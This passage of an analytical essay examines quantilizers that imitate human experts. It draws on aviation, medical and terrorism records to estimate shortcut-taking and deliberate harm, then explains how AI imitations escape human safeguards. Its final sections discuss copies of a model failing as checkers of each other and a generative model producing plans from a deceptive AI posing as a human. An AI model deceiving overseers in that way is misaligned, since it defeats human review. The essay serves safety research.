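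The NTSB concluded that the omissions were intentional and habitual, but it couldn't interview the pilots about their reasons. It suggested "procedural drift" as an explanation, citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. When people repeat a check for years and never see it catch anything, they may come to regard it as unimportant and stop doing it. These two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other, so nobody else was there to notice. Large airlines often pair pilots with new colleagues, which makes it harder for this kind of habit to form.

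A calculation with invented rates shows why experience didn't correct the habit. Suppose that pilots leave the lock on once in 10,000 takeoffs and that the check catches 99 of every 100 such mistakes. They would then attempt a takeoff with locked controls once in a million times if they did the check, and 100 times as often if they skipped it. Even so, a crew that always skipped the check would have a 98% chance of making 175 takeoffs without trouble.

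After the accident, the National Business Aviation Association analyzed 143,756 business flights from 2013 through 2015. Werfelman's *Bad Habits* (2016) reports that crews failed to complete the control check on about 18% of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the study, most of these crews made a partial check, while about 2% of flights began without a valid check. These figures don't establish the article's claim that nearly a fifth of pilots "habitually" neglected the check, because the same rate could result from a fifth of crews skipping part of it every time or from all crews doing so occasionally.

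### Do experts break more rules than novices?

These studies don't show how experience affects pilots in general. The cockpit audits compare flights with and without violations, not experienced pilots with beginners. The Bedford pilots had flown for thousands of hours, but two people are too few to generalize from.

The longer-serving doctors in Choudhry and colleagues' review often fell short of current standards. This is ambiguous evidence on whether senior doctors commit more violations, because a doctor who has never heard of a new standard is making an error, not a violation. Comparing how often doctors and nurses clean their hands wouldn't settle the question either, because both groups are trained professionals with different work.

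Experience may shift the balance from errors to violations. The National Academies guide says that inexperienced workers are prone to mistakes when they have to work out a solution from scratch. Workers who have gone a long time without an accident, or have recovered from several close calls, may become overconfident and take more risks. People also have to know a job fairly well before they can tell which steps they can leave out. This is plausible, but it isn't based on measured differences in violation rates.

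The workplace probably matters more than seniority. In the cockpit audits, 4% of flights had an unstable approach, coming in too fast, too steeply or off course shortly before landing. Some airlines kept that figure below 1%, typically by requiring crews to stabilize the plane earlier and by talking to pilots whose approaches had been unstable. Klinect and colleagues report that at Continental Airlines, approaches that broke the airline's stability rules fell by 70% between audits in 1996 and 2000, after it trained its pilots in managing errors. A designer may therefore get fewer violations by imagining "a pilot at an airline that monitors its approaches" than by imagining "a pilot with 20,000 hours".

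### Can breaking a rule keep work safe?

Dekker and another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, have questioned whether every departure from procedure should count as a fault. Written rules can't cover every situation, and skilled people often keep work safe by adapting to the circumstances. If so, a demonstrator who always followed the rules might be more dangerous than an expert who sometimes departed from them.

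Cord and Powell make a related argument in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, treating violations as a sign that a procedure may be flawed. They draw on 700 cockpit observations in the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command from 2019 to 2023. Crews committed at least one intentional violation on 40% of flights, usually involving checklists or the division of work between the two pilots. But only 10% of flights had a violation that the crew mismanaged, for example by failing to notice or correct it, and these rarely reduced safety margins. The command has used the findings to simplify its checklists.

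One flight in the airline audits shows both the appeal and the weakness of skilled adjustment. Air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots during the approach. The captain ordered the first officer to ignore the instruction and fly more slowly, so that the plane would be stable by 1,500 feet. That was a sensible aim, but the captain never told the controllers, who may have been relying on the assigned speed to keep other planes at a safe distance.

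In the airline data, flights with violations had about as many threats as other flights, which is rough evidence against the idea that crews broke rules mainly to cope with unusual difficulties. Observers counted the threats without weighing how serious each one was, so some violations may still have been responses to severe problems. The result also fits Cord and Powell's explanation, since a badly written checklist is equally inconvenient on every flight.

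Most violations do no visible harm. In the airline audits, about 20% led to a further error or another bad outcome. This doesn't mean the rest helped, and flights without any violations had the fewest errors. Unstable approaches are a clearer example of rule-breaking that usually does no harm. Crews continued 97% of them to a landing, although most airlines forbid this. Nine in ten of those landings were uneventful, and in the rest the plane landed too long, too short or well off the centerline. A pilot who continues is usually rewarded with a normal landing, just as NASA was rewarded with safe flights.

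Skilled adjustments can also fail outside the conditions in which people learned them. Some Gulfstream pilots knew that if the gust lock stuck, they could free it by briefly cutting hydraulic power to the controls. This works on a parked or slowly taxiing plane. At Bedford, one of the pilots apparently tried it at about 150 knots, when the force of the air on the tail made it useless. The crew could have stopped on the pavement by abandoning the takeoff at any time in the 11 seconds after one of them first said the lock was on, and the attempt probably contributed to their delay. The pilot may instead have been following the flight manual, which also prescribes cutting hydraulic power when a control won't move.

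Hollnagel and Dekker's argument therefore works best for exceptional violations and for rules that don't fit the job. It is a poor defense of routine omissions such as skipping the control check, which was not a response to anything unusual about the flight.

### Selecting for shortcuts

A quantilizer is meant to be safe because it can't make rare actions common. Shortcuts are already common, so this protection does little to exclude them. Suppose that a system imitates airline crews and treats each flight as one action. If v is the share of flights with a shortcut and t is the share of those flights that the system keeps, the share with a shortcut after selection is

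v × t / q.

With v = 0.49 and q = 0.5, the result depends on how shortcuts affect the score:

| Effect of shortcuts on the score | Shortcut flights that the system keeps | Selected flights with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Lower it | 30% | 29% |
| No effect | 50% | 49% |
| Raise it somewhat | 70% | 69% |
| Raise it above every other flight | 100% | 98% |

The last row is the worst case, which could occur if the score measured only time. Even this mild selection would then double the share of flights with a shortcut, from 49% to 98%. At q = 0.49 or below, every selected flight could contain a shortcut.

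The limit on expected cost still holds. With the invented rates from the Bedford example, suppose that 18% of crews skip the control check entirely. Crews would then attempt about 19 of every million takeoffs with locked controls. A system with q = 0.1 that gained points for leaving early might always skip the check, raising the figure to 100 per million. That is 5.3 times the crews' rate, within the permitted factor of ten. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how bad the accident would be and whether the system could recover as well as a skilled pilot when a shortcut went wrong.

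Selecting for shortcuts can also increase other errors, even if the shortcuts don't cause them. In the airline data, flights with a violation averaged between 3.9 and 7.5 unintentional errors, depending on how many of those flights had more than one violation. If the system chose those flights 98% of the time and chose at random the rest of the time, the average number of errors would rise by 30% to 56%. The increase would be smaller if errors lowered the score, for example by causing delays.

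As with the household's circuit breaker, the danger grows when several safeguards protect against the same accident. Suppose crews skip each of three checks 10% of the time, and skipping one check doesn't affect the chance of skipping another. They would then skip all three on one flight in 1,000. A system that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1 could skip all three on every flight.

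Retraining could produce a drift like NASA's. Suppose a developer trains each new version of a system on the actions that the previous version selected, with q = 0.5 each time. A shortcut that experts take 1% of the time, and that always scores highest, could double in frequency with each version. The seventh version would take it every time, although no version took it more than twice as often as the one before. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep measuring each version against the original experts.

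If records show whether someone completed a safety step, the designer can include that step in the score. The NTSB notes that the control check is easy to detect in flight data. Alternatively, the designer could discard every flight with a known violation before quantilizing. This removes 49% of the flights and makes each of the others 1/0.51, or 1.96, times as likely. With q = 0.5, any rare harm that remains could then be up to 3.9 times as likely as among the original crews. To keep the original limit of two, the designer would have to raise q to 0.98, which leaves almost no room for selection.

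Discarding violations would also remove the exceptional ones that prevent accidents. But it would miss decisions like those at NASA, where, according to Vaughan, managers had a signed waiver for each exception. To find such decisions, someone would have to compare the damage engineers now accept with the damage the original design allowed.

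## Estimating deliberate harm by people with dangerous skills

Experts who break rules rarely want to hurt anyone, but the very few who do have skills and access that most people lack. Ordinary work records seldom contain even one case of deliberate harm, so researchers usually start from known disasters and study the perpetrators. This makes it easy to forget how many practitioners never harmed anyone. Relative to the total number of practitioners, the known cases give little evidence that experts are more willing to do harm than other people. Experts are more dangerous mainly because they are more likely to succeed and can do more damage.

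### Willingness, ability and harm ceiling

The expected deliberate harm of an action is the product of three numbers:

willingness × ability × damage.

Willingness is the chance that the person tries to cause harm, ability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the harm ceiling is the most damage it could do.

Most harmful plans take several steps, so small differences in skill compound. Someone with a 50% chance of managing each of six independent steps has a 1.6% chance (0.5^6) of completing all six. Someone with a 90% chance at each step has a 53% chance (0.9^6), which is about 34 times as high, despite being less than twice as likely to succeed at any one step.

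The table applies this to the householder, the electrician and the grid engineer, using invented figures. It assumes that all three are equally willing to cause harm and that a successful attempt does the most damage possible.

| | Householder | Electrician | Grid engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Ability | 1.6% | 53% | 53% |
| Harm ceiling | $300,000 | $1 million | $1 billion |
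| Expected deliberate harm | 1 cent | $1 | $1,063 |

To be no more dangerous than the householder, the electrician would have to be about 113 times less willing to do harm, and the engineer about 113,000 times less willing. Allowing for usefulness puts the electrician's limit on harm below the householder's, but the engineer's remains far higher. If the system needs the top thousandth of the householder's actions but only the top fifth of the electrician's or engineer's, the 1/q guarantee limits deliberate harm to about $9 for the householder, $5 for the electrician and $5,300 for the engineer.

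Training raises ability almost by definition, but the most harm a person could do depends more on their field and their access. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that only large, state-like actors could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, while one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Access can also change while skill stays the same, as when a grid engineer retires and can no longer use the control room.

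Experts could be more or less willing than other people to cause deliberate harm. They have careers to lose, and professions turn away or expel some people who show warning signs. But a few people learn a skill in order to misuse it, as some of the September 11 hijackers did when they took flying lessons. Checks on people entering a profession can't detect a grievance or an illness that begins years later.

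### The risk-chain model

Skilled people may be more dangerous individually, but there are far more unskilled people. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) asks which matters more for deliberate biological attacks. In its model, an actor must pass N independent steps to get from intention to attack. The model assumes that actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. It also assumes that the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for weak actors to near certainty for strong ones.

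Under these assumptions, if an attack happened, a highly powerful actor would probably be responsible. Strong actors' advantage multiplies with each step an attack requires, while weak actors' advantage in numbers counts only once. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified version with two kinds of people shows the crossover. Suppose that 1,000 weak actors and 10 strong ones each make one attempt, with a 50% and a 90% chance of passing each step:

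| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 15.6 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

With six steps, a strong actor is 34 times as likely to succeed as a weak one, but there are 100 times as many weak actors, so they still account for more of the expected successes. Strong actors account for more once 1.8^N exceeds 100, which requires at least eight steps.

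Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. If weak actors have a one in 1,000 chance of completing one of the six steps and strong actors have a one in two chance, a strong actor becomes about 9,400 times as likely as a weak one to succeed overall, and the weak actors' hundredfold advantage in numbers no longer matters.

Later writers disagree about what the model showed. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, writes that Sandberg and Nelson found weak actors, as a class, to be the bulk of the danger. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson report the opposite as their main result and say that weak actors pose most of the danger when few steps are needed. Montague argues that their conclusion should be revised because one step is so much harder than the rest that only well-resourced actors could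 cause a global catastrophe, but this argument fits their abstract well. Montague bases the claim that this step is at least tens of thousands of times harder on reasoning about biology rather than on measurements.

A forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, attributes most of the risk to numerous, poorly resourced actors, on the expectation that technology will make attacks easier. The model can accommodate this by shortening the chain or weakening its steps. Hersman and Nelson, whom Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, object that AI companies focus too much on lone attackers and neglect states and terrorist groups.

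The model has two important limits for a designer. It estimates who would be behind an attack if one occurred, but not how likely an attack is. Its definition of "power" also covers money and staff, not just skill, so its strongest actors are more like governments than individual experts. If Montague is right, the most harm a biologist could do alone is less than the word "biologist" suggests.

### Pilots who crash on purpose

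Aviation has the best evidence on willingness, because governments investigate almost every crash. Kenedi and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, searched medical literature, accident databases and news reports up to April 2015, leaving out terrorism and military attacks. They found 65 pilots who had killed only themselves and 18 cases of murder-suicide, 13 of them by pilots. They give a total of 732 deaths for the 18 cases, although the individual entries add up to 727. The entries show how much the harm ceiling matters:

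| Perpetrator | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot on a passenger flight | 6 | 572 | 95 |
| Person flying another aircraft | 7 | 25 | 4 |
| Passenger | 5 | 130 | 26 |

The 13 "pilots" include a 15-year-old student and a mechanic who had just lost his job, so only the first row is clearly about experts. The six pilots in that row killed far more people per case, mainly because they were flying full airliners.

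Kenedi and colleagues cite 18 million commercial flights in 1998 and more than 36.5 million in 2014. If the average from 1982 through 2015 was 20 million a year, there were 680 million flights and one deliberate crash for every 113 million. If each flight had two pilots and each pilot flew 400 flights a year, that is 3.4 million pilot-years, with one deliberate crash for every 570,000. At that rate, about one pilot in 19,000 would deliberately crash a plane during a thirty-year career.

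The pilots' murder-suicide rate of 0.18 per 100,000 doesn't suggest that they are unusually willing to kill. Kenedi and colleagues put the rate in the US population below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. If that is a yearly rate, the pilots' rate is well below that limit, though it leaves out any killings they committed away from work. In the review's sample, 17% of the pilots who died by suicide, or attempted it, also tried to kill others, which is high compared with other groups. But the sample contains only cases involving aircraft, so it leaves out pilots who die alone at home, while those who crash airliners are very likely to be counted.

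The count of pilot suicides is probably too low. Kenedi and colleagues think US investigators identify suicide only when the evidence is overwhelming. Investigators found notes in 51% of the cases they classed as suicide, compared with 15–38% of suicides in general, so they may be overlooking suicides by pilots who leave no note.

Professional selection has an uncertain effect on the risk of deliberate harm. Kenedi and colleagues expect working pilots to have a lower suicide rate than the public because of medical screening, but some pilots conceal their history. A 2022 Insurance Journal article reports surveys in which 4% to 8% of airline pilots had contemplated suicide, about the same as in the general population. It also reports that a panel advising US regulators found no convincing evidence that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent deliberate crashes. In the cases Kenedi and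 colleagues studied, the airline pilots whose ages could be established averaged 39, and their known troubles included a bereavement, a breakup and conflicts at work, which can begin long after a pilot enters the profession.

Colleagues can limit a person's ability to do harm even when they can't change that person's willingness to do it. In five of the six airline cases, the pilot was alone in the cockpit. In the sixth, over Tokyo Bay in 1982, two crew members fought the captain for the controls, and 147 people survived.

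Deliberate crashes now account for a larger share of airline deaths, mainly because planes have become safer. According to Insurance Journal, accident deaths on Western-built jets fell from 5,005 in 2001–2010 to 1,858 in the following decade. From 2012 through 2021, other causes killed 1,745 people, while three crashes that the journal counts as deliberate killed 422, about a fifth of the total. No such crash happened in 2001–2010, but three in the 1990s killed 365, so there are too few to show a trend. Deliberate harm can become a large part of the remaining risk in a profession as ordinary errors become rarer.

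### Where the disputed crashes stand

Several of these cases are uncertain, and a few large crashes can change the totals considerably.

| Flight | Deaths | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | 44 | Kenedi and colleagues class it as probably deliberate |
| SilkAir 185, 1997 | 104 | Indonesian investigators found no cause; US investigators suspected the captain |
| EgyptAir 990, 1999 | 217 | US investigators blamed the relief first officer's control inputs but gave no reason for them; Egypt blamed a mechanical fault |
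| LAM Mozambique 470, 2013 | 33 | Namibia's final report attributed it to deliberate inputs by the captain |
| Malaysia Airlines 370, 2014 | 239 | Someone probably diverted it on purpose; Malaysia's report doesn't identify who or why |
| China Eastern 5735, 2022 | 132 | Early recorder data suggested that someone in the cockpit began the dive; a Chinese update in 2024 named no cause |
| Air India 171, 2025 | 260 | Final report pending in late November 2026 |

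An Air India plane crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025. The preliminary report indicated that both engines may have lost thrust after the fuel control switches moved to "cutoff" (The Pioneer, *Air India crash report delayed*, 2026). US officials initially thought the cockpit recording supported the idea that the captain had cut the fuel. India's investigators replied that it was too early for definite conclusions (The Express Tribune, *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews*, 2026). In a July 2026 court filing, the investigators disclosed that they had conducted a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind, but they did not say whom they had studied or what they had found.

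Later that month, the government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism but were still examining the thrust control module (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). This makes one mechanical explanation less likely. The Federation of Indian Pilots points instead to a possible electrical or system failure. Its simulator tests, described in Chitra's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*, suggest that the switches stayed in the "run" position during the first seconds of the flight.

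On November 18, 2026, the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation into the Air India 171 crash was nearly complete, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). James (2026) reported in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* that the final report needed another two to three weeks. Until investigators establish a cause, an analyst should calculate the risk both with and without this crash.

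Counting only the 1982 Tokyo crash, LAM Mozambique 470 and the 2015 Germanwings crash gives three deliberate crashes and 207 deaths. Adding every disputed case gives nine crashes and 1,203 deaths. The number of crashes, which measures willingness to cause deliberate harm, is therefore uncertain by a factor of three, and the number of deaths by a factor of almost six.

A system that imitates a pilot would probably not select a deliberate crash, because a crash would get the lowest score on any measure that rewards arriving. Deliberate harm is harder to remove when the person does it alongside good work.

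### Health workers who kill patients

Harold Shipman, a general practitioner in northern England, had a good reputation with patients. In 2000 a court convicted him of murdering 15 of them, and a public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later identified 215 victims between 1975 and 1998. He relied less on medical skill than on a family doctor's access to frail people and authority to certify their deaths. A patient satisfaction score would not have excluded him.

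Professional selection could have stopped Shipman. In 1976 a court convicted the young doctor of drug offenses, including forging prescriptions, but the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, let him continue practicing.

Britain had roughly 30,000 general practitioners at any one time, which gives about 720,000 doctor-years over those 24 years and one identified killing for every 3,300 doctor-years. Nearly all of that risk came from Shipman. A study that followed 1,000 general practitioners throughout the period would have had about one chance in 30 of including him. It would most likely have found no murders. If it had included him, it would have overestimated the rate by a factor of about 30.

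*Serial Murder by Healthcare Professionals* (2006), by Beatrice Yorker and colleagues, is the broadest survey of such cases. They found 90 prosecutions in 20 countries between 1970 and 2006, 54 of which had ended in convictions. Nursing staff made up 86% of those prosecuted and physicians 12%. About 40% of the prosecutions were in the United States.

Those percentages exaggerate the difference in risk between nurses and doctors, because there are many more nurses. If the US cases had the same mix, they included about 31 nursing staff and four physicians. During those 37 years, the country had on average about 1.6 million working registered nurses and 600,000 physicians. That gives roughly one prosecution per 2 million nurse-years and one per 5 million physician-years. The remaining gap doesn't show that more medical training makes people less willing to kill, because it could come from the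 small number of physician cases, from nursing assistants, whom the denominator omits, or from the greater time that nurses spend at the bedside.

Prosecutions are also an unreliable count of murders. Shipman killed patients for more than two decades before anyone stopped him, so other killers have probably escaped notice. Convictions can overcount murders too. Dutch judges convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of seven murders, partly because so many deaths had occurred during her shifts, but a court overturned the convictions in 2010 after scientists and statisticians challenged the evidence.

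### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US news organizations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. If the FBI was right, this is the clearest case of an expert using rare biological skill and access to commit murder.

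Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010. Its evidence included a genetic link between the mailed spores and a flask in Ivins's care, unexplained late hours in the laboratory before the mailings, and what investigators saw as attempts to mislead them. The department suggested that his motive was to revive support for a troubled vaccine program.

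A National Academies committee that reviewed the science at the FBI's request reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with an origin in the flask but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the Justice Department replied that its case had never rested on science alone. More than 100 people had potential access to the material, and investigators had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and compensated. The circumstantial evidence against Ivins is substantial, but the case is best treated as probable rather than proved.

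The alleged motive matters to a designer because a score that rewarded funding for vaccine research might have risen after the attack, so selection could have favored the attack. A score that measured how well the vaccine worked would not have risen.

In CTC Sentinel (2022), Audrey Kurth Cronin lists knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives among the most significant new sources of biological attacks, along with proxies for hostile states and irresponsible experimenters. A single case can't establish how common such scientists are. If 10,000 Americans a year worked with dangerous pathogens over 25 years, one attack in those 250,000 person-years would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 45,000 person-years to one per 10 million.

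The next table puts the professions side by side. All the denominators are rough, and the last is only the supposition above.

| Group | Cases | Years of work | Rate per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots who crashed a passenger flight, 1982–2015 | 6 | 3.4 million | 1 in 570,000 |
| US nursing staff prosecuted for serial murder, 1970–2006 | About 31 | 59 million | 1 in 2 million |
| US physicians prosecuted for serial murder, 1970–2006 | About 4 | 22 million | 1 in 5 million |
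| US scientists linked to a biological attack | 1, unproved | 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

These rates can't show which professions have members more willing to do deliberate harm, because they cover different crimes with different chances of detection, but they give a designer a starting range. A profession with no recorded cases can't be assumed safer than these unless its record covers a comparable number of years, because the 3/n limit applies to murder as well as to accidents.

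### Engineers in extremist groups

In *Why Are There So Many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog tested whether engineers are more drawn to violence. They studied 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 178 whose university subject they could establish, 78 (44%) had studied engineering.

If engineers made up 15% of graduates in those countries, an engineer would be (44/15) ÷ (56/85) = 4.5 times as likely as another graduate to appear in the sample. But membership was still extremely rare. Even if there were only 2 million engineers in those countries, the 78 in the sample would be about one in 26,000. The real share would be higher because the sample doesn't include every extremist, but many members never carried out an attack.

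Missing information may distort this result, because journalists and police may be more likely to mention an engineering degree than a literature degree. If none of the people whose subject was unknown had studied engineering, engineers would make up 19% of the whole sample, rather than 44% of those whose subject was known. That would still be well above engineers' share of the general population, which includes many people who never went to university.

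Another possibility is that extremist groups recruit engineers for their technical skills, or that members recruit their classmates. Gambetta and Hertog reply that engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, which also needed technical skills. They favor a combination of two causes: weak economies frustrated the high ambitions of many engineers, and engineering may attract people who prefer clear order and firm answers. The second cause is hard to test because engineering courses in many of these countries admitted only the best students, who may have differed from others in ambition and background as well as outlook.

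Why the pattern exists matters less to a designer than whether it would apply to the imagined engineer. The contrast with left-wing groups suggests that it might not, since willingness seems to depend on place, period and political cause as well as profession. But even a 4.5-fold difference in willingness is small compared with the effects of skill and access. In the six-step example, skill multiplied the chance of success by 34, and access to the grid raised the maximum possible harm to a thousand times the electrician's.

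## From real experts to a machine's imitation of them

A profession's safety record can make an AI system that imitates its experts look much safer than it is. Records of crashes, malpractice and murder describe people who work alongside colleagues, can lose their licenses and do one job at a time. The system has none of these limits unless its developer builds in substitutes. It may also lack the skill that made the experts' actions safe, or imitate a kind of expert who never existed.

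### Safeguards that stay with the human

| What limits a human expert | What happens when a system imitates the expert |
|---|---|
| Colleagues catch mistakes and can intervene | Nobody checks the work unless the developer adds a reviewer |
| A board can suspend the license of one careless person | The board usually has no authority over the system |
| Fear of lawsuits and prosecution makes people careful | The system may copy that care but has no such fear of its own |
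| Tired people make mistakes, but they also give up on long plans | The system doesn't tire, though it may copy tired people's mistakes |
| One person can do only one job at a time | Thousands of copies can work at once |

The effect of liability is the easiest to overlook. An electrician who worries about lawsuits may test a circuit twice, and a system that learns from that electrician's work will learn to do the same. But a quantilizer that selects for speed can drop the second test. If a new law makes electricians more careful, the system will keep imitating the old recordings until its developer retrains it. The law still has some influence on the system, but only through the developer, who can also be sued.

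Fatigue can raise or lower the risk. A surgeon's record includes mistakes made at the end of a long shift, which a machine need not repeat. But tiredness and boredom also stop people from carrying out harmful plans. If an angry engineer has a 50% chance of losing interest before each step of the six-step plan from the discussion of deliberate harm, the engineer is 64 times less likely to finish than someone who never loses interest. A system that copied the engineer's first step and then kept going would lack this protection.

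### One career and a billion actions

Suppose each decision an expert makes has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a disaster. Over a career of 100,000 decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1%, so about 99 in 100 experts will retire without one. A widely used system that takes a billion actions at the same risk will cause 100 disasters on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can multiply the risk by up to ten, which would raise the average to 1,000.

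A whole profession runs the same risk as the system if it does the same amount of work. Ten thousand experts who each make 100,000 decisions over a career also make a billion decisions and cause 100 disasters on average. But those disasters are spread over about thirty years, or roughly three a year. If it takes a year after the first disaster to find the cause and change the rules, the profession will have about three more in that time, while a system that takes a billion actions a year will have about 100.

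To keep the chance of any disaster in a billion actions below 1%, the developer would need to get the risk per action down to about one in 100 billion. By the 3/n rule, establishing that would take a record of at least 300 billion jobs without a disaster.

### Copies with the same faults

Copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, while people in a profession make different ones. Suppose 10,000 engineers each look after one substation, and each has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong setting for a new safety device. About 100 substations will have the wrong setting. If copies of one system with the same 1% chance of error look after all the substations instead, there is a 99% chance that every setting is right and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are wrong.

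The expected number of wrong settings is 100 in both cases, but the expected cost may differ greatly. Suppose each wrong setting costs $10,000, and a $1 billion blackout follows if half of the substations are wrong at once. The engineers' mistakes cost about $1 million. The copies have a 1% chance of causing $1.1 billion in damage, for an expected cost of $11 million. A quantilizer could restore some variety by drawing at random from many simulated engineers, but any fault in the model that simulates them would still affect every draw.

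A copy of an expert is also a poor substitute for a colleague when checking the expert's work, because it shares the expert's faults. In the earlier example, a surgeon's colleagues caught nine out of ten dangerous mistakes, which left harm in one operation out of 1,000. If a copy did the checking, missed the half of the mistakes that came from shared faults, and caught nine out of ten of the rest, harm would occur in 5.5 operations out of 1,000.

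Language models also tend to be overconfident when they review their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer presented as their own response with their confidence in the same answer presented in the user's message. Every model was significantly more confident when the answer appeared as its own, and its confidence was then a worse guide to whether the answer was right. The study recommends placing the answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence estimate. This is an easy improvement for a developer who uses one copy of a model to check another, but it can't supply knowledge that both copies lack.

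One advantage of copies is that a developer who finds and corrects a fault can update them all within days, whereas retraining 10,000 engineers might take years.

### Starting what only an expert can finish

Imitation can go wrong when the system is less skilled than the expert, as Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shows in *Against mimicry* on Arbital. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The rest of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can, however, fail in almost exactly the same way as the person. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because only its failures closely match what the person does.

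The KL divergence introduced earlier is one such measure. A robot that always fails has a divergence from the person of ln(1/0.05), or about 3. A robot that sometimes stacks the blocks slowly has an infinite divergence, because the person never does that. A quantilizer's limit gives the same perverse result. With q = 0.05, it allows the robot to fail every time, which is 20 times the person's rate, but never to stack the blocks slowly.

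A gap in skill between a system and the expert it imitates is more dangerous when the expert's first step is safe only because of what the expert can do next. Suppose an electrician starts a difficult repair on a live panel, finishes it safely 99% of the time, and recovers from 95% of the failures. One repair in 2,000 then ends in an accident. A system might start the repair just as often but finish only 80% of the time and recover from half of its failures. One in ten of its repairs would end in an accident, 200 times the electrician's rate.

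This increase comes before any selection, and the 1/q guarantee doesn't limit it. The guarantee assumes that an action has the same expected harm whoever takes it, but here the harm from starting the repair depends on who has to finish it. The problem is worse when the demonstrator is an expert, because ordinary people seldom start work that takes an expert's skill to finish, so a householder would leave the panel closed.

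Christiano suggests having people operate the AI system's own equipment by remote control, with help from simpler AI systems where the task is too hard for a person alone. An electrician working through a robot's slow arms would probably stop attempting repairs that the arms couldn't finish, and the recordings would then show suitable caution. But Christiano still regards direct imitation as seriously flawed, and considers the most sensible fallback to be maximizing something, such as a person's rating of how well the system reproduced the intended behavior. Maximizing brings back the danger that quantilizers are meant to limit.

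### When the system leaves familiar ground

A system that makes a mistake the expert wouldn't have made can end up in a situation that the expert's recordings may not cover. To study such situations, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted neural networks to expert demonstrations of simulated robot tasks, including one with a robotic hand. The networks predicted the expert's action and how much that action might vary. The predicted variation was reasonably small close to the demonstrations. It should have grown farther away, where the networks had little or no data, but it fell almost to zero.

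This false certainty matters when a KL penalty holds a system close to the predicted expert. For predictions that follow a normal distribution, the main part of the penalty is

(difference between the two average actions)² / (2 × predicted variance).

If the system turns a valve 10 degrees farther than the network predicts, this part of the penalty is 0.5 when the predicted standard deviation is 10 degrees and 50 when it is 1 degree. The penalty therefore pushes the system hardest to follow the network where the network has little basis for its predictions.

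In the experiments, this made learning slow, unstable and less successful. Using a type of model that becomes more uncertain further from the data largely solved the problem. These were training failures in simulation, not accidents, but expert demonstrators could make them more common, because good pilots rarely get into serious trouble and recordings of their flights therefore contain few examples of recovering from it.

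### Asking for a more capable person

A designer can skip collecting recordings of experts and ask a generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing, to produce what an expert would do. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt that describes a good person who wants to accomplish a task. The model may respond with the plan of someone who only believes they are good. Adding that the person is extremely capable should produce better plans, but it also raises the odds of a bad outcome. Jermyn's example is a biologist whose beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier.

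A short calculation shows how far this can go. If P(expert) is the share of the population who are experts, then for any action a,

P(a | expert) ≤ P(a) / P(expert).

The 1/q guarantee also applies to choosing experts, with their share of the population in place of q. If one adult in 200 is an electrician, no act can be more than 200 times as likely among electricians as among adults in general. A quantilizer that then takes the top fifth of electricians' actions can multiply the population's risk by up to 1,000, the same limit as if it had taken the top thousandth of everyone's actions. Choosing an expert is itself a form of selection, and in the worst case it is no safer than selecting more strictly from everyone's actions. It is much safer if electricians' harm is far less than 200 times the average, but only evidence about electricians can show whether that is true.

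Jermyn's second concern is that the model may stop imitating a human. As the designer asks for better and better plans, the model may describe biologists more brilliant than any likely to exist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Suppose the model gives a one-in-100,000 chance that the author of a plan isn't human. If human authors write a competent plan one time in ten and non-human authors always do, only about one competent plan in 10,000 has a non-human author. But if a plan is so good that human authors would write it one time in a million and non-human authors one time in two, the chance that its author isn't human is 83%.

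Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying generative model to the same extent that it is more powerful. One reader replied that this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than systems that optimize without imitating people. Another suggested feeding the model's better outputs back into its training, so that the standard for good human work in the model rises gradually. This did not reassure Jermyn much, since a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system.

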